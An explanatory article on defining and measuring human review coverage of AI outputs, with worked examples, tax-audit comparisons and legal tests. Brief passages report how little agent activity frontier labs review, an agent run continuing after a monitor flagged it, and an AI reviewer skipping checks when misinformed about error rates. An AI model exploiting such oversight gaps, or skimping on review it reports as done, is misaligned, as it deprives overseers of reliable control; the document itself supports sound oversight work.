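# Human review coverage of AI-produced work: how to define, measure and project it

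## What review coverage measures

Review coverage is the share of an AI system's outputs that a person inspects. An output is one countable piece of AI work, such as a reply to a customer, a change to a program, a payment or a decision to take down a post. Coverage equals the number of outputs a person reviewed divided by the number the system produced, with both counted over the same scope and period. If a support chatbot sent 20,000 replies in March and staff read 500 of them, coverage that month was 2.5%.

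Software engineers used the measure before AI wrote much code. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) defined it as the proportion of code changes that had been reviewed, and calculated it for several open-source projects. Version 5.0 of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, had a review on record for 10,003 of its 10,163 changes (98%), while VTK, a graphics toolkit, had one for 554 of 1,431 (39%). Code review here means that developers other than the author check a change by hand before it enters the main code repository, as defined in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). Today the change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed edit that other people can read, comment on and send back before someone merges it into the shared code base.

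Some people who report "review coverage" mean a different fraction. McGill, in *Review Coverage*, a help page for a commercial engineering-metrics tool, defines it as the percentage of changed files that received at least one reviewer comment. Under that definition, a reviewer who closely reads all ten files in a pull request but comments on only one scores 10%. Anyone who quotes a coverage figure therefore needs to say which fraction it is.

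### Full, spot and exception-based review

In full review, a person looks at every output. A doctor who reads and signs every letter that software drafts to her patients has 100% coverage. In spot review, a person looks at a selected part of the output, as when a call centre manager reads 20 of the week's chatbot conversations, chosen at random. In exception-based review, people see only the outputs that a rule, a model or a complaint has flagged. An online shop might let an AI agent issue refunds and have staff check only those that exceed $200 or that customers dispute.

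Spot review and exception-based review can produce the same coverage but differ a good deal in which errors they find. Twenty conversations drawn at random resemble the rest of the week's conversations, apart from chance differences. Refunds above $200 may not resemble smaller ones, so the error rate that staff find among them may be far from the overall rate. A mistake on a $30 refund that nobody disputes will go uncorrected. But if the flags are good at picking out errors, people who read 2% of outputs may find much more than 2% of the errors.

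Many teams have no rule for choosing what to review. In *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, Pan describes a week in which AI agents open forty pull requests. The team reviews the six that touch payment code, skims a few more, and merges the rest because the automated tests passed. Pan objects that this habit has no measurable coverage. The team could count its reviews afterwards, but without a known method of selecting them, it couldn't use the count to estimate how the other pull requests turned out.

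The companies that build the most advanced AI models rely on exception-based review for their own internal agents, and coverage is very low. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate Anthropic's coverage from its published figures. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, so coverage of all transcripts is at most 0.0001%. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that reviewers see between 0.001% and 0.01% of the work sessions of internal coding agents. These figures count only dedicated safety review, not engineers reading an agent's code in the ordinary course of work, and the Anthropic figures come from a single internal platform.

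### Why coverage became a concern

For a long time nobody needed to plan for coverage, because reading kept pace with writing. The software engineer Osmani (2026) attributes this to luck in *Agentic Code Review*, since experienced engineers happened to read a change faster than their junior colleagues wrote it. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou, who works for a company that sells tools for this problem, recalls developers who opened one or two pull requests a day, which a teammate went through over coffee. In most other office work too, including letters and insurance decisions, a supervisor could look at a fair part of what a team produced because the team produced it slowly.

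AI has made writing code much faster, but people still read it at the same speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May 2026 its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. They are a better measure of reviewers' workload, because reviewers have to read the lines whatever their value. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

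*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the constraint as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. A team can properly review everything only if V × L ≤ C. With 1,000 outputs a week at six minutes each, it needs 100 hours a week. If output rises to 5,000 and the team still has 100 hours, the ratio C/(V × L) drops to 0.2, and either some outputs go unreviewed or each review gets shorter. Plain review coverage reflects only the first of these changes. Measuring the second requires effective coverage, which weights each review by its chance of catching an error.

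An example in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* shows how easily the share of decisions reviewed can be confused with the number of reviews. An insurer goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, its review team does not grow fivefold, and the share reviewed falls from 10% to perhaps 5%. But at those rates, the number of reviews rises from 100 a week to 250. A team of the same size working at the same pace would still complete only 100, or 2% of decisions. To reach 5%, the reviewers would have to work more hours in total or spend less than half as long on each decision.

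People in other fields report the same problem. In a March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST, the US standards institute, lists the difficulty of scaling human monitoring during rapid rollouts among the barriers that practitioners and researchers describe.

### Interception and estimation

People review AI output for two purposes, and how much coverage matters depends on the purpose. The first is interception, where a reviewer finds a bad output and stops or corrects it before it does damage. The second is estimation, where reviewers look at some outputs to learn how often the system goes wrong.

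When reviewers pick outputs at random, the share of errors they catch is, on average, coverage (the share of outputs reviewed) multiplied by the detection rate (the probability that a review catches an error in the output reviewed). Even a perfect reviewer who sees 4% of the output will on average catch only 4% of the errors. To intercept an error, the review also has to happen before the output takes effect, or at least while someone can still reverse it.

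The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on the number of outputs reviewed. If a share p of outputs contains an error and reviewers check n of them at random, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. The total number of outputs does not appear in the formula, which Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, calls a crucial insight for statistics students. The total matters only when the sample is a substantial portion of it.

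Suppose reviewers check 400 outputs at random and find errors in eight, or 2%. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/400), which comes to about 1.4 percentage points. The same 400 reviews do very different work as interception, depending on how much the system produced:

| | 10,000 outputs | 1,000,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | 4% | 0.04% |
| Errors present, at a 2% rate | 200 | 20,000 |
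| Errors that 400 perfect reviews find | 8 | 8 |
| Errors that remain | 192 | 19,992 |
| Margin on the estimated error rate | ±1.3 points | ±1.4 points |

The slight difference in the last row comes from the finite population correction, which OpenStax's *Finite Population Correction Factor* introduces for samples that make up a noticeable share of the population. The correction multiplies the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the total number of outputs. For 400 out of 10,000, the factor is 0.98, so the margin shrinks from 1.37 points to 1.34. For 400 out of a million, the factor is almost exactly 1.

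Eight errors in 400 reviews give an estimated error rate of 2%, with a wide margin of 1.4 points either way. The symmetrical formula behind that margin is rough with so few errors. Wilson's interval, which suits rare events better, runs from 1.0% to 3.9%. The team would need about 1,600 reviews to halve the margin, almost regardless of how much the system produces. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice the errors in the work they check. If they miss half, they will on average find four errors in 400 reviews instead of eight, and the estimate will be 1%. More reviews by the same people will narrow the margin but won't correct the estimate.

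A small sample can still stop many errors if somebody acts on the result. Manufacturers have long worked this way. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces the method to the testing of bullets for the US military in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing all of them would have left none to ship, but testing none risked failures in battle. Inspectors instead tested a random sample from each batch and accepted or rejected the whole batch on the result. NIST stresses that the aim is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, rather than to estimate its quality. Pan proposes the same method for AI agents. If three of 50 sampled pull requests from one workflow are defective, people should review the rest of that batch. The sample needed grows much more slowly than the batch. Pan gives 50 for a batch of 500 and 125 for one of 3,200, so coverage falls from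 10% to about 4%. However, sampling prevents harm only if the batch is held until the sample has been reviewed, and many organisations use AI because they do not want to wait.

So a percentage makes sense as a target for interception, and a number of reviews for estimation. A company that reviews 400 randomly chosen outputs out of a million can estimate its error rate reasonably well if its reviewers are good, but it cannot claim that people check what its AI sends out.

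### Quality, skill and the reasons for a fall

Review coverage does not measure the quality of the AI's work. A system that errs once in a thousand outputs and one that errs once in five can both have 10% coverage. Coverage also does not measure the reviewers' skill or thoroughness, because an output counts as reviewed whether an expert spent an hour on it or a novice glanced at it.

The evidence from software is mixed, and it is a poor basis for treating high review coverage as proof of good software. McIntosh and colleagues compared components of Qt, VTK and ITK and found that those with lower coverage tended to have more defects after release. But coverage added significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases they studied, and they concluded that coverage alone does not guarantee few defects. Reviewer participation seemed to matter more. Using their models, they attributed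 up to five additional defects in a component to lax participation, compared with up to two for low coverage. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google's Chrome browser. Whether they found an effect of the review measures, which included the number of reviewers and the length of discussion, depended on the choice of variables. Models without any review measures fitted as well or better. Review may still be useful, because troublesome components may have both more reviewers and more defects, which would hide a benefit.

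Coverage also doesn't show how much review a task needs. Reviewing five per cent of outputs may be plenty for a tool that tags holiday photographs but reckless for one that approves loans. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research and development needs and the oversight it gets. Coverage relates only to the second quantity. Chan and colleagues also point out that organisations sometimes forgo oversight they could carry out, because of cost or negligence.

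A fall in coverage is hard to interpret on its own because it may or may not be deliberate. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has chosen to largely stop reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, runs an automated check before anything merges, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani thinks this is rational for Chen but would be a mistake for a team with many users. He contrasts it with data from Faros AI, an engineering analytics vendor that tracked 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. "Nobody chose it," Osmani writes. That is his interpretation, since the data don't show why reviews were missed. But the median duration of a review rose by more than 400% over the same shift, which is consistent with reviewers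 being unable to keep up.

A deliberate reduction in review needs evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewer was itself an AI model. When told nothing about the reliability of the drafts, it checked every line of all 20 and corrected nothing. At those stakes the review was not worth doing, but this was known only because someone had counted. Mistaken trust led to too little checking. When the researchers told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% and it was really 30%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no checking, compared with none of 40 when they gave it the true rate. *Counting the Bandages* proposes that anyone who wants to stop reviewing should first collect about 3/q reviews that find no error, where q is the error rate below which skipping review would be acceptable. If the true rate were q, a run of that many clean reviews would have only about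 a 5% chance of occurring. For an acceptable rate of 1%, that means about 300 clean reviews, all on the kind of task that people will no longer check.

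## Choosing the unit and the denominator

An online shop's AI service agent handles 2,000 conversations with customers in March. It sends 14,000 messages, takes 3,000 actions on customers' accounts, such as cancelling an order or changing an address, and pays out $90,000 in refunds. Reviewers read 100 of the conversations in full. Review coverage for the month is 5%, 7%, 13% or 44%, depending on what the shop counts:

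| Counted by | Produced | Reviewed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Messages | 14,000 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Account actions | 3,000 | 400 | 13% |
| Refunds | $90,000 | $40,000 | 44% |

All four figures are correct. They differ because the reviewers picked unusual conversations. The average conversation in March led to $45 of refunds, but the 100 that people read averaged $400. If the reviewers had drawn 100 conversations at random, all four figures would probably have been near 5%, though a few very large refunds could still have moved the last one.

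One formula produces all of them. Each output i has a weight wᵢ, and rᵢ is 1 if a person reviewed it and 0 otherwise. Coverage is Σwᵢrᵢ / Σwᵢ, summed over every output in the chosen scope and period. Coverage is 5% if every conversation has a weight of 1, and 44% if each is weighted by the money refunded in it. It's best to settle these choices before anyone has seen the results, because otherwise a manager who wants to reassure customers can quote 44% and a critic can quote 5%.

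### The unit

A good unit is something that can be wrong on its own and that a reviewer can judge. If the shop worries about false statements, it should count messages. If it worries about orders cancelled by mistake, it should count account actions, or perhaps decisions, since one decision to close an account may trigger five actions. Conversations are the natural unit for reading, because a message often makes little sense without the ones before it. But a large unit can hide partial reading. A reviewer who opened 100 conversations and read only the last message in each could report 5% coverage by conversation, even though coverage by message would be 0.7%.

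Sometimes the available records determine the unit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely people supervise AI agents, which act through "tool calls" such as running a program or sending an email. Anthropic could not group the calls made by its business customers' agents into sessions, so it analysed about a million calls individually. About 73% of them appeared to have a person involved in some way. With Claude Code, its own programming tool, it could follow whole sessions. New users let the tool run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These session percentages can't be subtracted from the 73%, which is a share of calls.

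Counting by call also gives long jobs more influence. An agent that edits files 500 times counts 250 times as much as one that answers a question in two steps. This matters because people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. The estimates also measure involvement, which is a looser standard than review.

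A unit can also change size over time. DX, a firm that measures developers' productivity, analyzed more than 400 companies in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) and found that the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. A team that reviewed 90% of its pull requests in both months would report the same coverage, even if its typical pull request had 64% more lines to read.

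### The weight

Counting every output equally makes sense when an error in any of them would do about the same harm, but the harm often varies. Suppose one of the agent's 14,000 messages is a notice about delayed deliveries that goes to 5,000 customers, and every other message goes to one. Leaving the notice unreviewed lowers coverage by less than 0.01 percentage points if messages are counted equally, but by 26 points if they are weighted by recipients.

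Money, people affected and views are all reasonable weights, but they become known at different times. The shop knows the size of a refund before paying it, so it can have a person review large ones first. A social media company learns how many people saw a post only after publishing it. It can then calculate what share of views went to reviewed posts, but it needs a forecast of views to choose which posts to review before publication.

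Checking small refunds adds little to coverage weighted by money, and refunds averaged $26 in the 1,900 conversations that nobody read. A message that reveals a customer's address to a stranger involves no refund, so its weight is zero. The shop should publish an unweighted count next to any weighted figure.

### Final outputs, steps and drafts

Much of an agent's work never reaches a customer. Suppose that in March the shop's agent also looked up 40,000 records and wrote 6,000 drafts that it didn't send. Reviewers saw only its final outputs, meaning sent messages and completed actions, and reviewed 1,400 of those 17,000, or 8%. That is 2% of all 63,000 recorded steps.

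*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions before release. Supervision therefore has to include the steps an agent takes, while the work is under way. For example, if the service agent opens the wrong customer's file, notices, and then answers from the right one, the reply is correct and the privacy breach is visible only in the lookup.

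Most lookups are trivial, and counting them all makes the denominator so large that coverage will be close to zero however well people review. Separate figures are more useful, one for outputs that reach somebody or change something and another for steps that involve personal data or money.

Scope also includes which systems are counted. Anthropic's figures for its internal agents cover only one platform, and Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI reports monitoring "most" deployment settings, not all. An agent that runs outside the covered systems is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so it cannot lower the percentage.

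The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes also depends on which code is counted. Claude writes more than 80% of the lines merged to production. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but Anthropic explains that they included scripts and experimental code. These two scopes would give different denominators for review coverage of "AI-written code."

### Work that people and AI did together

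Suppose the agent drafted all 14,000 messages, but staff rewrote 2,000 of them before sending. None of the rewritten messages were in the 100 conversations that reviewers read, which contained 1,000 messages. If the shop treats the rewritten messages as human work, coverage by message is 1,000 out of 12,000, or 8%. If it treats them as AI work, coverage is 1,000 out of 14,000, or 7%. If it also counts rewriting as review, coverage rises to 3,000 out of 14,000, or 21%.

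*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes authorship of a code change as no longer binary, since a person may ask an AI system for code, revise it by hand and then ask for more. It separates AI assistance, where a person controls the process, from AI authorship, where an AI system appears to have produced a substantial part of the change. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a large archive, because few teams record who controlled the process.

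DX uses a simpler rule, counting code as AI-authored if AI generated it "without major human rewrites". Developers estimate the share themselves, and it rose from 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 51.9% in the second. DX warns of bias in both directions, because developers may overlook code from fully autonomous agents, or exaggerate if they think their employer rewards AI use. It interprets the answers as the share of coding work that people delegate to AI, rather than a share of lines. These estimates would make a poor denominator for coverage.

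Logging authorship as the work happens is more precise. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) used records of whether an AI feature or a person produced each changed byte to calculate the AI share of every line. A team with such records could use the share as a weight, so that a line that is 40% AI-written adds 0.4 to the denominator. This avoids an abrupt cutoff at 50%, but it can understate the importance of a small edit, since a programmer who changes one character may have fixed the only bug in the line. The study also pooled inline suggestions, which a person accepts one by one, with edits by agents, which may run unattended. A coverage measure should count these separately.

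If nobody keeps records at the time, it is difficult to reconstruct them. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, tested two leading detectors on Python files that mixed human and AI lines. The better one reached an F1 score of 0.56 for individual lines and 0.48 for larger chunks. (F1 combines the share of flagged lines that really are AI-written with the share of AI-written lines that the detector finds, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

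Labels on pull requests only partly help to identify AI-produced work. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) ran an automated check on 200 pull requests from a set that was supposed to be human work. The check found no sign of AI in 109 of them, but nine explicitly credited an AI tool and another 73 looked suspicious. Even finding no sign of AI is weak evidence of human work, because a programmer who uses AI on their own computer may leave no trace in the pull request.

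*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that software metrics have no standard way to separate human authorship from generated text. AI work misclassified as human drops out of the coverage calculation. If people review this misclassified work less often than labelled AI work, the published coverage will be too high. A team that cannot attribute its work reliably should include all of it, human and AI, in the denominator and report the clearly labelled AI work separately.

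### Decisions not to act

Suppose customers asked for a refund in 900 of the March conversations, and the agent paid 600 and refused 300. The $90,000 includes only the refunds it paid. Reviewers could check all 600 and report 100% coverage by money without seeing any customer the agent had wrongly refused.

Decisions not to act drop out of the denominator because most records list only things that happened. A payment has an amount and a date, but a refusal may exist only as a sentence in a conversation. If a fraud-detection system screens 10,000 insurance claims and flags 200, staff who review all 200 have covered every flag but only 2% of the system's decisions. Any fraud it missed is among the other 9,800 claims. Likewise, a platform that counts only the posts it removes omits the harmful posts its software left up.

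Leaving refused refunds out of the denominator hides wrongful refusals, and it also means that those errors can raise coverage. If the service agent had wrongly refused another $30,000 of refunds that nobody was going to review, the denominator would have fallen from $90,000 to $60,000, and coverage by money would have risen from 44% to 67% without any more review.

The remedy is to count every occasion on which the system had to make a decision, such as each refund request, claim screened or post assessed. This works only where those occasions can be listed. The service agent might also have failed to warn a customer that somebody else seemed to be using their account, and no log records every warning it could have given. Reviewers can find such omissions by reading whole conversations, which is a good reason to keep the conversation as one of the units.

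### Before or after release

Suppose people approved 150 of the 400 reviewed account actions before the agent carried them out and read about the other 250 later. Coverage would be 5% before release and 8% after release. These add up to the 13% in the table, but only the reviews before release could have prevented a mistake.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several points at which a person can step in: approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching the work, inspecting the result or investigating an incident. If an agent does something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

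This matters more when people can't undo what the AI did. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which suggests that late review can often still repair the damage. But the company's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and by that standard all 14,000 of the service agent's messages are irreversible.

Delay also matters when an agent keeps working. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts, they almost always do so within a week. Reviews after three minutes and after six days count equally towards coverage, so a coverage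 figure should come with a typical delay or a deadline, such as the share of outputs reviewed within 24 hours.

### Reviews that are still to come

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 conversations every month, and reviewers eventually read 100 from each. They read 60 in the month of the conversation, 30 in the next month and ten in the month after that. On March 31 the shop's figures look like this:

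| Month of conversation | Reviewed so far | Coverage so far | Coverage at the end of its own month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 5% | 3% |
| February | 90 | 4.5% | 3% |
| March | 60 | 3% | 3% |

The third column falls steeply only because the later months have had less time for review. The last column compares the months at the same age and is flat. The shop could also wait until the end of May to publish March's figure, or publish it at once and mark it as provisional.

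Dividing the reviews completed in a month by the outputs produced in that month can misstate coverage when volume changes. In March, this correctly gives 5%, or 100 reviews out of 2,000 conversations. Suppose volume doubles to 4,000 in April, and reviewers are still on course to read 5% of each month's conversations at their usual pace. They complete 160 reviews in April, so the calculation gives 4%, even though coverage of April's conversations will reach 5% once the later reviews are done. If output shrank while reviewers worked through a backlog, the result could exceed 100%.

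Long windows can hide gaps in review. A monthly figure of 5% might mean 10% for two weeks and nothing for the next two, while the reviewer was on holiday. If a fortnight without review would be dangerous, the shop needs weekly figures as well.

### How totals mislead

A total can fall while every part of it rises. Take two teams that each produce 1,000 outputs in one quarter. In the next, team B starts to rely heavily on AI:

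| | First quarter: reviewed / produced | Coverage | Second quarter: reviewed / produced | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 500 / 1,000 | 50% | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| Team B | 100 / 1,000 | 10% | 1,080 / 9,000 | 12% |
| Total | 600 / 2,000 | 30% | 1,630 / 10,000 | 16.3% |

Both teams review a larger share of their work than before, yet total coverage falls by almost half. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens because team B, which has always reviewed a smaller share, now produces 90% of the outputs instead of 50%.

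Holding the mix of work constant separates the two effects. If each team still produced half of the outputs, the new rates would give a total of 33.5%, a rise of 3.5 percentage points. The shift of work towards team B lowers the total by 17.2 points, so the actual change is a fall of 13.7 points.

The total still matters, because the number of outputs that no person reviewed rose from 1,400 to 8,370, and the people who receive them have reason to care. Managers can use the team figures to judge whether people have become less diligent, but customers need the total to know how likely it is that someone checked the output they received. A simple average of the two teams' percentages, which also gives 33.5%, would badly mislead those customers.

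### Tax audits as a comparison

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long published a coverage statistic and has had to make most of these choices. Its "examination coverage" is the share of tax returns that it audits. The current edition of its annual statistics (IRS, 2026), issued on June 5, covers the fiscal year to September 2025.

In the IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026), the denominator is all returns filed for a given tax year. The numerator is the number of those returns that the agency has audited or is auditing, so it includes both closed audits and audits in process. An audit that the IRS has yet to open adds nothing. For individual income tax, the figures at the end of September 2025 were:

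| Tax year | Returns filed | Audits closed | Audits in process | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 150.7 million | 872,542 | 4,611 | 0.6% |
| 2021 | 161.2 million | 498,386 | 11,989 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 161.7 million | 421,832 | 50,781 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 160.9 million | 119,805 | 39,461 | 0.1% |

The IRS counts each audit under the year of the return, rather than the year the auditor worked on it, and calls this the most accurate measure of coverage. Coverage looks low for recent years because the agency normally has three years after a return is due to assess more tax, so it can still open many audits for 2022 and 2023. It does not estimate these future audits, but it shades the two years in its tables and warns that their percentages will increase. The figure for 2021, the most recent year outside the normal limit, should change less, although the IRS has longer if a taxpayer has seriously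 understated their income, and no time limit in cases of fraud.

The figure for 2023 may not eventually reach 0.3%. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* reports that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024. The low figure for 2023 may therefore reflect a real decline as well as unfinished work. Comparing 2023 with earlier years at the same age, using older editions of the Data Book, would separate the two.

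Counting audits in process barely changes the coverage rate for most individuals, but it greatly raises the rate for big companies. For tax year 2023, the IRS reports coverage of 21.9% for corporations with at least $20 billion in assets, or 125 of 570 returns. It had closed only 25 of those audits, so counting closed audits alone would give 4.4%. According to Morgan Lewis' *corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026), the number of corporate audits in process has risen since 2020 while the number closed has fallen. The choice matters more as unfinished audits accumulate, because reported coverage can hold steady while the IRS finishes fewer audits. Likewise, an organisation that counts an AI output as reviewed once it has assigned a reviewer could report steady coverage while completing fewer reviews.

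The IRS measures audit coverage as a share of returns rather than dollars, but it breaks the figure down by income. For tax year 2021 it audited 0.3% of all individual returns, 0.9% of those with income between $1 million and $5 million, and 6.6% of those with $10 million or more. Readers learn more from this breakdown than they would from a single income-weighted percentage, because they can see which groups get little scrutiny.

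The IRS's *Compliance presence* page reports 497,621 audits closed in fiscal year 2025 and 987,460 cases in which automated matching found income that taxpayers seemed to have left out. The IRS does not count those cases as audits. Including them would roughly triple the number of checks and change what the statistic measures.

People who file no return are missing from the denominator, like the refunds that the service agent refused, so avoiding tax by never filing does not lower examination coverage. The IRS sent individual non-filers about 3.2 million notices in fiscal year 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor, and closed 592,773 cases in which it prepared a return on a taxpayer's behalf.

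### What a published figure should state

AI companies have no shared rules like these. Pistillo and colleagues found that each reports on its internal agents voluntarily and by its own metrics. OpenAI's published data concern work sessions escalated for review, whereas Anthropic's concern transcripts that people read. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish regular measurements, including how well they oversee their agents' actions. Such figures will be comparable only if each comes with its definition. The service agent's could read as follows:

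| What to state | Service agent, March |
|---|---|
| Unit and weight | Conversations, each counted once; refunds in dollars as a second figure |
| Raw numbers | 100 of 2,000 conversations; $40,000 of $90,000 |
| Scope | All conversations on the shop's website, but not its telephone agent; messages and actions, but not lookups or unsent drafts |
| Mixed work | Includes AI drafts that staff rewrote; rewriting does not count as review |
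| Decisions not to act | Conversations include 300 refused refund requests; the dollar figure does not |
| Period and cut-off | Conversations from March 1 to 31; reviews completed by May 31 |
| Timing | Of 400 account actions reviewed, people approved 150 before they took effect |
| Selection | Conversations with the largest refunds first |
| Reviewers | Who they were, and what they had to do for a review to count |
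| Breakdown | Coverage and volume for each team or product, with the previous period alongside |

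## Deciding what counts as a human review

Suppose a company's AI agents submit 1,000 pull requests in a month. Review coverage for that month could be as low as 20% or as high as 100%, depending on what the company accepts as a review:

| Test | Pull requests that pass | Coverage | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to someone | 1,000 | 100% | Log of notifications or of the review queue |
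| Opened | 850 | 85% | Access log with name, time and version |
| Approved or rejected | 900 | 90% | Decision with name, time and version |
| Commented on in substance | 200 | 20% | Text of the comment and the lines it concerns |
| Judged by an independent person with the knowledge and authority to reject it | 400 | 40% | The decision, plus records of who set the agent to work, what the reviewer knows and whether they could block the change |

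The first two tests are weak because a notification log proves only that somebody could have looked, and an access log proves only that somebody's account opened the page. Approval is better evidence because a named person has made a decision, but the record has to identify the version they approved. If the agent changes the code after approval, the version that goes live has not been approved.

In this example, people approved or rejected more pull requests than they opened, because someone ticked 120 of them in a list and approved them together. It is safer to count only the pull requests that people opened and then approved or rejected, which gives 780, or 78%.

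A substantive comment, such as a question about how the code handles a failed payment, is good evidence that a person engaged with the work. But requiring one would exclude careful reviews that found nothing to comment on. If the agents improved, there would be fewer problems to comment on, and measured coverage would fall even if reviewers read as much as before. The company could ask reviewers to note what they checked, though some would soon paste the same sentence every time.

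The last test also depends on who the reviewer is. Of the 780 pull requests that people opened and decided on, 330 were decided only by the person who had requested the work, and 50 only by people who didn't know that part of the code or had no power to block it, which leaves 400 that pass. The test doesn't show how carefully those reviewers read, which has to be measured separately, by time spent and errors caught.

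### Independence, knowledge and authority

The invoker is the person who gave an AI agent the task. When the agent writes the code, the invoker is arguably not its author, so a team may count her approval as the required review by someone other than the author. She knows what the change is for and may have already corrected the agent several times.

However, the invoker is badly placed to notice her own mistakes. Suppose she asks an agent to delete customer records after five years, when company policy is to keep them for seven. The agent writes code that does what she asked, and she checks it and approves it. A colleague who knew the policy might have caught the error. The invoker's review is still worth having, but it should be reported separately from independent review. It accounts for 33 percentage points of coverage in the coverage example, and the worked example on GitHub covers how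 much it matters in practice.

Being accountable for a change gives the person who requested it a good reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't give her the fresh view of the task that an independent reviewer would have. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Asked about a case in which one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, about 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable for how it behaves, and 14% would hold the person who approved it accountable.

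The survey also suggests that many reviewers lack the knowledge that the strictest test requires. While 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effects on the wider system, and 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, and the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if human review looks inadequate. Still, a team that reports 82% coverage based on approvals could have a much lower figure if it counted only reviews by people who knew the code.

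A reviewer's authority to block a change is easier to document. Permission settings show whether the reviewer can block one, and past decisions show whether managers overrule reviewers who do. A reviewer who has rejected nothing in 2,000 reviews may have no real authority, or the work may have been good.

A rejection is often strong evidence of review, so the denominator should include rejected work as well as merged work. But people can also reject work without reading it. Osmani describes how the maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, turned down a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request because nobody had the capacity to review it. Those lines should not count as reviewed.

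### Bulk approval and summaries

Someone who approves 120 pull requests from a list without opening the individual changes has made one decision about a batch and reviewed none of the pull requests. If they read 20 and accept the rest based on those, the company can report 20 reviewed and 120 accepted. Sampling this way is legitimate as long as the company doesn't count the other 100 as reviewed.

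Standing permission also does not count as human review. An engineer who lets an agent run all tests without asking has approved a type of action, and each later run is an output that no person reviewed. The permission may be sensible, and it belongs in a description of the company's controls.

Summaries are harder to classify because the reviewer does read something. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a loan and gives the loan officer a summary that describes the applicant's income as unstable. If the system misread a payslip, the officer can't tell from the summary. She has reviewed the reasoning but not the facts behind it. If the payslips are attached and she compares them with the summary, she can catch the error, and the review should count.

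A useful test is whether the reviewer could have found the important errors from the material in front of her. To check this later, the company needs a record of what the screen displayed and which documents she opened. Without that record, it should report the work separately as "summary reviewed".

### Legal tests

Legislators and regulators have had to define human involvement because they place extra restrictions on decisions made without it. These restrictions mostly cover decisions that seriously affect people, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker. *What is ADM?* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an AI summary of a meeting as an example that would usually fall outside the rules. Most code changes would also fall outside them, but the legal definitions are still useful to anyone writing a standard for review.

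Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that official guidelines from 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage.

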